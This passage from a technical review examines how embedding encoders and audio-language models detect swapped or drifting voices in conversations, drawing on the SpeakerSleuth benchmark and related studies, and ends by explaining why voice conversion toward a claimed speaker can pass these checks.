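An investigator with a suspicious call is in the harder position. Nobody supplies two altered copies of each turn for comparison.

The reference method did much worse on one collection, DailyTalk, where it chose the genuine recording 27% of the time with WavLM and 0% with ECAPA-TDNN. Hard audio would push the score towards 33%, the rate expected from guessing, so a score of zero suggests a systematic fault. DailyTalk has only two speakers, a man and a woman. If the reference recordings came from the wrong speaker, ECAPA-TDNN would prefer the gender-swapped copy every time. Lee and colleagues' annotators did check the references, so the fault may instead lie in the scoring software. Either way, these results are weak evidence of how well a correct reference would work.

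### From celebrity interviews to conversations

ECAPA-TDNN has an equal error rate (EER) of about 1% on celebrity interviews, yet it flags most consistent dialogues here. The "any turn" rule accounts for some of the difference. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of consistent turns and misses 1% of swapped ones, and the errors are independent. Over five turns, it would pass 95% of consistent dialogues and flag 99% of swapped ones. If both error rates were 20%, it would pass 33% and flag 92%. Pairwise ECAPA-TDNN passed 36% and flagged about 87%, so error rates of roughly 20% per turn would be enough to produce similar results.

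Other researchers have measured similar error rates on difficult speech. *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (2026) reports an average EER of 20.3% for a standard ECAPA-TDNN on classroom recordings, in which children and adults talk over a babble of other voices. Further training on classroom speech lowered the EER only to 16.4%.

Short recordings also raise the equal error rate (EER). *FineSpeaker* (2026) reports that ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 8.8% on full utterances from CN-Celeb, a Chinese speech collection, and 18%, 24% and 31% on three sets of short excerpts. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) combined WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN and got an EER of 0.97% on full VoxCeleb1 recordings. On one-second segments, even a method designed for short speech had an EER of 8.3%. The paper describes this as a 54.8% reduction, which implies an EER of about 18% for the ordinary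 combination.

However, the ordinary combination did better than the specialised method at three seconds. SpeakerSleuth's turns average about four seconds, so the typical turn is probably long enough if the speech is clean. Shorter turns are a greater concern, because an unreliable embedding from a single "yeah" can cause the whole dialogue to be flagged as inconsistent.

Lee and colleagues' detailed results suggest that the style of speech matters even more. The table shows how the pairwise method performed on each collection. "Passed" is the share of consistent dialogues in which the method flagged no turns, and the other columns give the share of swapped turns it flagged.

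| Collection | ECAPA-TDNN: passed | Gender swap | Similar voice | WavLM: passed | Gender swap | Similar voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinga | 2.8% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 94.8% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| AMI | 26.1% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 56.5% | 54.4% |
| Behavior-SD | 24.5% | 81.8% | 38.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| DailyTalk | 56.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55.0% | 60.3% |

With the same encoder and threshold, the check passes 56% of consistent studio conversations and 3% of consistent conversations from films and television. Actors shout, whisper and put on voices, often over background sound. In *Playing a Part*, Brown, Huh and colleagues (2020) collected film speech from 856 people. Speaker recognition models that worked well on interviews did far worse on the film clips, and adapting them to film speech recovered only part of the loss. The review *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites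 similar problems when older encoders compare shouted or whispered speech with normal speech.

A lower threshold would avoid falsely flagging many of those actors, but it would miss more swaps in the other collections. A user with a new recording may not know which collection it most resembles.

WavLM may also have been less accurate to begin with than its best published results suggest. *Speaker Vector HuggingFace*, a documentation page for the malaya-speech toolkit, lists an EER of 6.7% for the same Microsoft model whose example code uses the 0.86 threshold. Lee and colleagues do not say which version of WavLM they used, so its error rate on easy speech could be well above the 0.4% to 0.6% that Chen and colleagues reported for the large model.

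### Did the encoders hear the voice or the converter?

In SpeakerSleuth, all of the swapped turns but none of the genuine ones passed through FreeVC. An encoder might therefore give a swapped turn a low score because the converter altered the sound in a way unrelated to the speaker's identity. The annotators removed conversions that sounded robotic, but software can pick up traces that people do not hear.

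Converting a turn to its own speaker's voice would separate the two explanations, because the recording would then contain processed speech but no change of speaker. If a check flagged these turns as often as real swaps, it would be reacting to the converter. Lee and colleagues describe no such control.

Swaps that change the speaker's gender should be much easier to detect than swaps to the most similar voice available, but the detection rates in the main results differ by at most about two percentage points. For ECAPA-TDNN, this could be because it flags nearly everything. That can't explain the WavLM results, because WavLM misses most swaps of both kinds. Perhaps FreeVC gives all its output some common quality that lowers the scores, or it doesn't reproduce the similar voices closely enough for their similarity to matter.

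Behavior-SD is a rough natural experiment because its genuine turns are already synthetic, so a converted turn should stand out less by its processing. WavLM flagged 1.3% of the swapped turns there, compared with 38% or more in each of the other collections. ECAPA-TDNN flagged 38% of the similar-voice swaps, compared with more than 90% elsewhere. Clean sound alone does not explain the drop, since both encoders did well on the studio recordings in DailyTalk.

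This result would make sense if some of the success on human speech came from traces left by the converter. But the collections differ in other ways too. The synthetic voices may be more alike, and ECAPA-TDNN still flagged 82% of the gender swaps. The comparison strengthens the case for running the control but can't replace it.

*Salmon* (Maimon, Roth and Adi, 2024), a set of tests for models that predict how speech continues, splices real recordings of different people reading the same sentence instead of using a voice converter, so the voice changes partway through. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the original recording than to the spliced one, and guessing gives 50%. The best model on this task, which receives pitch as a separate input, scored 83.0% when the second speaker could be anyone and 88.5% when the second speaker was of the opposite gender. Listeners scored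 91.5% and 98.6% on small samples of the same material.

With real voices, a change of gender was easier to detect, as expected. Maimon and colleagues tested a different kind of model, but their design has a related weakness. Only the false recording contains a splice, so a model could score higher by detecting an abrupt join instead of a change of speaker. Splicing together two recordings of the same speaker would control for that.

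### What the choice of swaps leaves out

SpeakerSleuth contains only swaps that an annotator could hear. This makes its labels trustworthy, but it excludes the swaps that would worry an investigator most, those a trained listener would miss. Its detection rates therefore apply only to audible swaps.

Lee and colleagues used ECAPA-TDNN to choose the similar voices and then tested it as a detector of those same voices. This put it at a disadvantage, because the chosen voices were the ones it was least able to separate from the speaker. A different set of voices might have been harder for WavLM. The disadvantage made little difference overall, but it may have contributed to ECAPA-TDNN's sharp drop on the similar voices in Behavior-SD. A fairer comparison would use a third encoder to select the voices.

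DailyTalk supplies 31% of the benchmark's dialogues, all spoken by the same two people, so its high detection rates mainly show that the encoders can recognise those two. Every swapped dialogue has exactly one false turn among five, so the benchmark does not test calls in which an impostor replaces most of the turns.

### Voices that drift

A voice can also change gradually, without anyone swapping a turn. Developers of text-to-speech software call this *speaker drift*, and several have measured it by cutting long generated recordings into pieces and comparing each piece with a reference.

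*A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) compared two-second pieces of each utterance with the reference and found that similarity declined as the utterance went on in every system tested. Scores typically varied by only 0.02 to 0.03 between pieces, which would seldom move a turn across a threshold.

Drift gets worse in longer recordings. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with up to about an hour of generated speech. When the software cloned a voice from a sample, similarity in the longest recordings fell noticeably within a few minutes. When it continued an existing recording, the voice stayed much steadier, for more than 30 minutes even in the longest group. The report identifies cumulative drift, rather than wrong words, as the main limit on very long generation.

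A single similarity score for a whole recording can hide drift in the voice. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) divided generated speech into five 10-second segments and found that settings which produced a closer match at the beginning could lead to more drift later. *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) also used 10-second segments, with WavLM and another encoder, and found a downward trend in similarity for VibeVoice, a system that generates a long recording in one pass.

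The pairwise and centroid checks can miss gradual change because no single turn stands out. Suppose neighbouring turns in a five-turn conversation have a similarity of 0.6, and the similarity falls by 0.1 for each further step apart. The first and last turns then have a similarity of only 0.3, but each has an average similarity of 0.45 to the other turns. The middle turns have higher averages, so the conversation passes the pairwise check. It also passes the centroid check, with a largest distance of 0.28. Comparing every turn with the first would expose the change, since the last turn's similarity would fall below 0.4.

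These measurements come from text-to-speech, and voice conversion may drift less. Many text-to-speech systems base each new sound on those they have already generated, so small errors can accumulate. A voice converter receives new speech from the source speaker in every turn and can apply the same description of the imitated voice throughout.

*A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) treats speaker drift as a separate detection problem. Its method computes embeddings for short, overlapping segments of an utterance and measures the similarity between each pair. It then uses a language model to classify, from those scores, whether the speaker has changed. Natural examples of drift were rare, ambiguous and expensive to label, so the test recordings contain deliberate changes of identity that human annotators confirmed. As in SpeakerSleuth, this selection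 favours changes that people can hear.

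## Experiments with audio-language models as judges of the speaker

An embedding check requires someone to choose a threshold, and it doesn't explain its result. An *audio-language model*, which accepts sound as well as text and answers in words, seems to avoid both problems. A user can give it a whole conversation, ask whether one person spoke all the turns, and ask for an explanation. Lee and colleagues built SpeakerSleuth mainly to test whether such models can do this.

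### From sound to a yes or no

Most audio-language models have three parts. *Spooftral* (Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) describes them for an open model called Voxtral. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound. An adapter of a few small layers shortens this sequence and converts it to the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the sound and the written question together and computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

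Voxtral and many other audio-language models use the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser. Whisper learned to produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so little in its training favoured preserving the details that distinguish one voice from another. In *PALM-Bench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) suspect that this kind of training reduces a particular person's voice to coarse traits such as gender or age.

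The threshold does not disappear either. It is hidden in the token probabilities. Thebaud and colleagues recover a continuous score by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}$$

A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60 for one pair of recordings, and 0.05 and 0.90 for another. It prints "No" both times, but the scores, calculated as the natural log of the "Yes" probability divided by the "No" probability, are −0.7 and −2.9. If the first pair comes from one speaker and the second from two, a threshold of −2 classifies both correctly. A model could therefore answer "No" to every question and still have a low equal error rate (EER).

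Companies often give users only a model's text answer. For such models, Thebaud and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and used it as the score. No model used more than 16 different values, so many pairs of recordings received the same score. Lee and colleagues used only the one-word answer, so they could not choose the decision threshold, which depended on the model's training.

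### Twelve models on swapped turns

Lee and colleagues gave each model a reference recording of at least three seconds, followed by the speaker's five turns. In the prompt, they told the model to consider only the voice and to answer "yes" or "no". The table shows their results, published in 2026, for models released in 2024 and 2025. The last column is for the task of picking the genuine turn out of three candidates, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

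| Model | Consistent | Gender swap | Similar voice | Balanced accuracy | Right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.6% | 39.3% | 64.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4% | 45.5% | 12.0% | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| OmniVinci | 81.6% | 46.1% | 20.9% | 57.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 88.1% | 29.9% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
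| GPT-4o Audio | 72.9% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 78.8% | 24.9% | 24.3% | 51.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 54.5% | 49.3% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 32.0% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 51.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 50.2% | 36.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 85.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 42.8% | 49.5% |

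A rule that compared only the speakers' genders would pass every consistent dialogue, catch every gender swap and miss every swap to a similar voice. Its balanced accuracy would be 75%, about ten percentage points higher than the best model's.

Several models' answers barely depend on the audio. Audio Flamingo 3 outputs "consistent" about 99% of the time, whichever version of a dialogue it receives. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B flags 72% of the gender swaps, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also flags 68% of the untouched dialogues, so the 72% is almost no evidence that it can detect the swaps.

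Only a few models flag dialogues clearly more often when they contain a swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags 26% of consistent dialogues and 72% of gender swaps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flags 3% and 46%. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni show smaller increases. All four do much worse on swaps between similar voices, whereas the embedding methods detected both kinds of swap about equally often. This suggests that the models rely heavily on gender or a closely related cue such as pitch.

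MiniCPM-o's balanced accuracy is below 50%, although a model that ignored the sound would score about 50%. The low score is probably due to an error in the data. The same 85.3% accuracy on consistent dialogues appears in a different experiment with the same model. In the extended benchmark with four voice converters, this figure is 99.8%, but adding converters should not change it because the consistent dialogues contain no converted speech. With 99.8%, MiniCPM-o's balanced accuracy would be 50%.

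The top two models also switch places on the extended benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash rises to 66.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls to 60.3%, partly because Pro passes fewer of the consistent dialogues. In another extension, with ten turns per speaker, Pro scores 69.3% and Flash 56.3%. The results are too mixed to show which model is better, but neither is close to reliable in any of these tests.

### The question changes the answer

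When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the voice in a dialogue was consistent, it detected only 12% of swaps to a similar voice. When they instead asked which turns, if any, came from a different speaker, it identified the swapped turn in 72% of those dialogues. For gender swaps, the rate rose from 46% to 90%.

Some of this increase arises because Flash flags more dialogues overall with the second question. It named at least one turn in 36% of consistent dialogues, compared with 3% that it flagged with the first question. But in dialogues with a similar voice, about 39% of the turns it named were the right ones. Random choice among five turns would give 20%, so the model had evidence of the swap that its yes-or-no answer did not reflect.

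The selection task supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the genuine turn 81.5% of the time and Flash 75.6%. Using only the speaker's gender to rule out the opposite-gender copy, then guessing between the other two, would give 50%. Both Gemini models and Qwen3-Omni score higher than that, so they must use some information beyond gender. The other nine models score 50% or lower.

The pairwise and centroid checks are better at this task. But when Lee and colleagues asked for a ranking of all three candidates, with the genuine turn first, the similar voice second and the opposite gender last, these checks got the full order right only 55% to 59% of the time. They found the genuine turn but ordered the other two little better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the full order right 71.5% of the time. It is worse at recognising a particular voice but better at detecting that one of the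 wrong voices is much further from it than the other.

Background sound may have helped some models. Qwen3-Omni picked the right candidate 82% of the time in film and television dialogues, but only 48% in studio recordings and 43% in synthetic conversations. If the converter weakens music or room noise, a model can match the genuine turn to its neighbours by their shared background sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy varied much less, from 76% to 87%, and was highest on the clean studio speech.

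### Adding the rest of the conversation

In the main experiment, the models received only one person's turns. When Lee and colleagues added the other participants' turns as text, expecting that the context might help, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's detection of gender swaps fell from 70.3% to 3.3%.

Flash-Lite made little use of the voice to begin with, although that drop makes it look as if the model stopped using it. The next table gives the share of dialogues that each model flagged, counting every wrong answer on a consistent dialogue as a flag. A model that uses the sound should flag a much larger share of the dialogues with a gender swap than of the consistent ones.

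| Model | Main test: consistent | Main test: gender swap | Text added: consistent | Text added: gender swap | No reference: consistent | No reference: gender swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 46% | 8% | 17% | 3% | 41% |
| OmniVinci | 18% | 46% | 1% | 2% | 12% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 12% | 30% | 7% | 9% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59% | 70% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
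| Phi-4-multimodal | 21% | 25% | 39% | 39% | 8% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 72% | 66% | 47% | 53% | 38% |

Flash-Lite went from flagging most dialogues to flagging almost none, but its balanced accuracy fell only from 55% to 48%, so the text mainly changed its default answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better example of lost sensitivity because the gap between how often it flagged swapped and consistent dialogues shrank from 43 points to 9. For OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, the gap nearly disappeared.

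Lee and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize text over sound, so a dialogue that reads naturally passes as consistent. This fits the results for Flash, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni well, but not those for Phi-4-multimodal, which judged dialogues inconsistent more often when it received the same coherent text. Phi-4 hardly distinguished swaps from consistent dialogues in either condition, so its change is only another shift in the default answer.

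Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are harder to explain. With the text added, it got 66% of consistent dialogues wrong and flagged only 47% of the gender swaps, for a balanced accuracy of 37%. It would have scored 50% if it had ignored the voice. But when Lee and colleagues asked it which turns were wrong, with the same text present, it answered "none" for 97% of the consistent dialogues, which contradicts the 66% error rate. One possible cause is that the scoring software could not read many of its answers and counted them as wrong, which would lower the scores on all three versions. Lee and colleagues do not report how often that happened. The answers about individual turns support their explanation for this model too, since its score for finding a gender-swapped turn fell from 62.5 to 7.9 out of 100 once it had the text.

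Besides adding text, the longer prompt labels every turn with a speaker's name, and these labels attribute all five turns to one person. It also separates the recordings from one another. Testing a prompt with the labels but without the other participants' words, or one with unrelated text of the same length, would show how much each change contributes.

There is independent evidence that adding text alone can make a model's judgments less accurate. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o Audio whether two audiobook clips came from the same speaker. It was right 61.5% of the time from the sound, 53.5% when they added automatic transcripts, and 51.8% when they added correct transcripts. With 200 pairs, each figure is uncertain by several points, but accuracy fell with both kinds of transcript. The clerk in Ruth Adler's company would do better to leave the transcript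 of the call out of the prompt.

### Removing the reference, or using nothing else

Many people who receive a suspicious call have no reference recording. Lee and colleagues found that several models were more likely to judge a speaker consistent without one. Without a reference, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B passed 98.5% of consistent dialogues, up from 32%, but detected only 3% of gender swaps, down from 72%. They conclude that a reliable judgement requires a reference.

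Removing the reference had mixed results. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B barely distinguished the versions even with a reference, so removing it mostly changed the model's default answer again. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about as well without a reference as with one, and OmniVinci's balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 63.5%, close to the best score in the main test. Both of these models can evidently compare the turns with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's yes-or-no answers showed the same odd pattern as before, with more errors on every version, and it also got worse at finding the swapped turn.

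In a further test, Lee and colleagues presented each turn separately with the reference, asked the model whether the speaker was the same, and marked the dialogue inconsistent if any answer was "no". Nine of the twelve models flagged more than 80% of the dialogues in every version. GPT-4o Audio judged 0.2% of the consistent dialogues to be consistent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18%. By contrast, MiniCPM-o and Audio Flamingo 3 passed most of the consistent dialogues but also missed most of the swaps. Lee and colleagues take this as proof that a model needs all the turns together.

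For Gemini 2.5 Pro, much of the problem is the "any turn" rule. The model passed only 18% of consistent dialogues, but if errors on the five turns are independent, it wrongly rejected only about 29% of genuine turns, since $0.71^5\approx0.18$. It rejected 82% of gender-swapped turns and 68% of turns in a similar voice. Its answers on single turns are therefore more informative than its 55.5% balanced accuracy on whole dialogues suggests, and a rule that counted rejections or compared probabilities might use them better. Such a rule would probably not help GPT-4o Audio, because it rejected nearly every clip.

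More genuine speech seems to help with selection. When the models had only the reference, and not the speaker's other four turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success in picking the right candidate fell from 81.5% to 50.3%, and Flash's from 75.6% to 65.8%. Among the three models with the best selection scores, longer clips also gave better detection.

### Gender without identity

SpeakerSleuth combines the difficulties of five turns, a voice converter and a hidden threshold. Thebaud and colleagues tested a simpler ability by giving models two recordings of celebrities from VoxCeleb1 and asking for the confidence figure described earlier. The prompt first told the model to describe each speaker's gender, accent and manner of speaking. Their results, published in 2026, are EERs, so they don't depend on where the threshold is set. The extended list draws pairs from the whole collection, and the hard list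 contains only same-gender pairs.

| Model | EER, original list | EER, extended list | EER, hard list | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (June 2025 version) | 22.6% | 21.9% | 38.9% | 0.05% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 32.9% | 31.0% | 31.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.2% | 37.1% | 47.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.0% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 43.6% | 43.0% | 43.9% | 16% |
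| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 45.6% | 44.3% | 0.4% |

ECAPA-TDNN had EERs of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.96% on the same lists.

Four of the six models named speakers' genders correctly more than 90% of the time, and a short calculation shows how far that alone would take them. Suppose a rule knows only gender, and that a share $q$ of the different-speaker pairs have the same gender. The rule can reject every pair of opposite gender without error. To balance its two kinds of error, it must also reject some fraction $r$ of same-gender pairs at random, which gives a false-alarm rate of $r$ and a miss rate of $q(1-r)$. Setting these equal gives

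$$\text{EER}=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

VoxCeleb1's speakers are about 45% women and 55% men, so about half of randomly drawn different-speaker pairs have the same gender, and a judge that used only gender would have an EER of about 34%. On the hard list, every different-speaker pair has the same gender ($q=1$), so that judge's EER would be 50%. Qwen2.5's EERs of 34.8% and 45.4% are close to these values, so most of its success could come from gender, with accent or some other cue helping a little on the hard list. GPT-4o Audio does clearly better on both lists.

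Gemini 3 Flash named the speaker's gender correctly 92% of the time. If its mistakes on the two recordings are independent, comparing the genders it named would give an EER of about 37% on the extended list. Its confidence scores gave a worse EER of 45.6%, so the model could identify a difference in gender and still fail to use it in the score.

Other tests also find that these models distinguish voices only coarsely. In *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026), a large collection of speech with written descriptions of the speakers, six of eight models judged gender with 94% to 98% accuracy. On pitch, they performed near chance when the true and false descriptions were one step apart, but rejected 82% to 94% of false descriptions that were three steps away. Investigators need help telling apart two people of the same gender with fairly similar pitch.

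Audio Flamingo 3's figures deserve little weight because Thebaud and colleagues excluded unreadable answers, which left less than a quarter of the pairs to score. *SpeakerLLM* (Nam, Heo and colleagues, 2026) counted unreadable answers as wrong, and the same model scored 54.5% accuracy on pairs from the original list. *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a similar policy, which put another model, Qwen2-Audio, below random guessing on a fake-speech task. Counting unreadable answers as failures is more realistic because they are of no use to someone who needs a verdict on a particular call.

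### Why GPT-4o and Gemini change places

GPT-4o Audio performs best among the models that gave mostly readable answers in Thebaud and colleagues' test, but it performs close to chance in SpeakerSleuth. Gemini models perform best in SpeakerSleuth but poorly on VoxCeleb1.

The results conflict partly because the two studies tested different models. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, which Thebaud and colleagues did not, and Gemini 3 Flash appears only in the VoxCeleb1 test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the only Gemini model in both studies, does badly in each, but it scores slightly above GPT-4o Audio in SpeakerSleuth and well below it on VoxCeleb1.

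The choice of measure explains some of the remaining difference. A model's confidence scores can rank pairs well even if its threshold for answering yes or no is badly placed. GPT-4o Audio seems to have this problem, since it answered "different" to nearly every single-turn question in SpeakerSleuth. But a bad threshold cannot explain its 40.7% on the selection task, which doesn't use one. That score is below the 50% that gender alone would give, although the model identified gender correctly 97% of the time in tests by Thebaud and colleagues.

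The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause. Thebaud and colleagues had the model describe each voice before judging it. Lee and colleagues demanded a single word or letter at once, which gave it no room to write down that one voice was male and another female. In a separate SpeakerSleuth task, models ranked a genuine recording and three synthetic copies by their likeness to a speaker. GPT-4o Audio put the right one first 7.3% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A score that far below chance suggests refusals or answers in the wrong format more than poor perception. (Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 48%, measured against human rankings.)

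Accuracy also depends on how the user supplies the audio. Manakul and colleagues raised GPT-4o Audio's accuracy from 61.5% to 74% by joining the two clips into one file and adding two solved examples, also joined together. With eight examples, accuracy fell back to 64.5%. Two human annotators scored 83% on the task. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, found a similar benefit in open models. Step-Audio 2's accuracy rose from about 53% to 68% when they joined the clips and asked how many speakers were present, on a test where the two speakers in each different-speaker pair had the same gender.

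No one has yet run GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same pairs with several prompts, so the published rankings reflect the tests as much as the models. The rankings are also becoming outdated. *SEAR* (2026), a benchmark on evidence for fake speech, already cites documentation for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-Audio-1.5, which are newer than any general-purpose model in these speaker tests. Newer models may well do better, but a user would need to test them on same-gender speakers to find out.

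### Training a model to recognise voices

Further training removes much of the weakness. Ren and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on nine million pairs of recordings, adjusting only 18 million added parameters in a model of about seven billion. They deliberately included difficult pairs, such as different speakers of the same gender or one speaker recorded on two devices. The table shows Kimi-Audio's accuracy before and after this training, alongside ECAPA-TDNN's. Each test set contains equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, so guessing gives 50%.

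| Test | Kimi-Audio, untrained | Kimi-Audio, trained | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clips, varying language | 68.4% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Chinese clips under 2 seconds | 53.7% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| Chinese clips of 2 to 6 seconds | 59.0% | 85.8% | 91.1% |
| Chinese clips over 6 seconds | 73.6% | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Chinese clips from different scenes | 51.3% | 77.7% | 80.1% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that the result for very short clips may indicate greater robustness in difficult conditions. That is possible, but the lead is only two points. Kimi-Audio's training also included speech from the same Chinese collection, and they do not state whether ECAPA-TDNN's did. ECAPA-TDNN, which is older and much smaller, is still ahead in the range of clip lengths that includes SpeakerSleuth's average turn.

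A method that takes less computation is to give the language model a speaker embedding directly. Thebaud and colleagues passed ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of two recordings through a single trained layer into TinyLLaMA, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it to answer "yes" or "no". Its EER was 1.87% on the original list, 1.03% on the extended list and 2.20% on the hard list. These error rates are much lower than GPT-4o Audio's. The language model adds a conversational interface, but on each list its error rate is about twice that of comparing the same embeddings by cosine similarity.

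The language model needs training to read the embeddings. When Thebaud and colleagues kept TinyLLaMA fixed and trained only the connecting layer, the EER on the original list was 5.48%. With the full method but only 600 training speakers, it was 3.57%. A larger language model, Ministral 3, did worse, with an EER of 14.76%, which they could not explain.

SpeakerLLM, a related design by Nam and colleagues, reached 96.1% accuracy on the original list, compared with 54% to 65% for three general models. It receives 48 tokens for each recording, 16 from a speaker embedding and 32 from the encoder's more detailed output before it averages over time. In a comparison of partly trained versions, accuracy was 86.5% with the embedding alone, 84.7% with the detailed output alone, and 95.6% with both.

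SpeakerLLM also has a version that explains its decision. It describes the recording conditions, compares the speakers' apparent age, gender, regional background and voice quality, and then decides. Nam and colleagues included training examples in which the descriptions match but the speakers differ, to discourage the model from treating similar descriptions as proof that the speaker is the same. Overall accuracy was 97.1% with the explanation and 96.8% without it. For different speakers with similar descriptions, accuracy was only 80.0% with the explanation and 78.5% without it.

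The explanations are less reliable than the verdicts. About 73% of the individual comparisons agreed with the known labels. The model's summary of whether the descriptions supported a match was correct 64% of the time, while always choosing the most common summary would be correct 53% of the time. A user could receive a correct verdict with wrong reasons. In a bank or a courtroom, fluent reasons might make a verdict more persuasive than its accuracy warrants.

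*TS-SP* (2026) trains the model's own audio encoder to preserve information about the speaker, instead of using an embedding from another model. It then freezes the encoder and trains the language model on pairs of recordings, with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score. Like the speaker encoders, any of these trained models may still accept a convincing imitation.

### Asking whether the speech is fake

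Some researchers ask audio-language models directly whether a machine produced the speech. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic speech in South-East Asian languages, found the models generally unreliable without special training. *ICLAD* (2026) attributes this weakness to training data that are overwhelmingly authentic speech.

Weizman and colleagues tested where in Voxtral the evidence of fake speech is lost. They froze the model, averaged its internal values over each recording, and trained linear classifiers to separate genuine from fake speech. One classifier used the adapter's output, before the language model, and the other used the language model's last layer. They then trained two adapted versions of Voxtral, one with the language model and one without it. The table gives EERs on the ASVspoof collections, a standard series of tests for synthetic-speech detectors.

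| Test | Frozen, before language layers | Frozen, after language layers | Trained, with language layers | Trained, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 5.48% | 7.17% | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone coding | 13.57% | 17.34% | 6.46% | 6.70% |
| ASVspoof 2021, media compression | 9.64% | 19.20% | 3.88% | 4.76% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 9.75% | 19.09% | 4.25% | 5.08% |

On ASVspoof 5, the classifier's error rate roughly doubles after the language layers. Weizman and colleagues infer that these layers, which are trained to process meaning, weaken the acoustic traces of synthesis. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' view that textual information displaces acoustic information, although the two studies concern different models and questions.

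The comparison may exaggerate the loss. A language model's last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, and earlier layers may keep more acoustic detail, as they do in WavLM. The traces could also still be present in a form too complex for a linear classifier to use.

Training makes the language layers useful again. The adapted model scores each recording by comparing the probabilities of two labels, "bonafide" and "spoof". Each label consists of three tokens, so Weizman and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens and subtract:

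$$S=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log P(\text{spoof}_i)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log P(\text{bonafide}_i)$$

The probability of each token in the label depends on the recording, the question and the label's earlier tokens. A higher score indicates "spoof" more strongly.

The full model, with about 1.2% of its parameters trained, reached an EER of 4.25% on ASVspoof 5, compared with 5.08% for the version without language layers. Part of that lead came from an extra training term that pushes the two labels' scores apart. Without that term, the full model's EER was 4.46%. The audio encoder matters more than the language layers. When Weizman and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the adapter and the language model, the EER was 7.01%. The best entry in the ASVspoof 5 challenge, which used additional training data and combined several models, reached 2.59%.

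The model was particularly weak at detecting voice conversion. The fakes in the ASVspoof 5 training set all came from text-to-speech systems. In the development set, which Weizman and colleagues used to check the model during training, the two types of fake it caught least often came from voice converters.

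## Tests against a voice converted to match the claimed speaker

Every swap in SpeakerSleuth made a turn sound less like the original speaker, whereas an impostor who calls pretending to be Ruth Adler uses the same kind of software to sound like her.

### Why a good conversion passes

A reference check computes the same kind of similarity score that developers use to evaluate their converters. If a developer raises that score from 0.3 to 0.6, a check with a threshold of 0.4 will start to accept the output. Using a different encoder from the developer's gives the check some protection, but only some, because both encoders are trained to place recordings of the same person close together.

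Here are invented similarities for four five-turn calls in Adler's name. Each check flags a turn that scores below 0.4.

| Who made the call | Turns with one another | Turns with Adler's reference | Pairwise check | Reference check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 0.60 | 0.55 | Pass | Pass |
| Impostor, own voice | 0.60 | 0.10 | Pass | Flag |
| Impostor, weak converter | 0.66 | 0.30 | Pass | Flag |
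| Impostor, strong converter | 0.66 | 0.58 | Pass | Pass |

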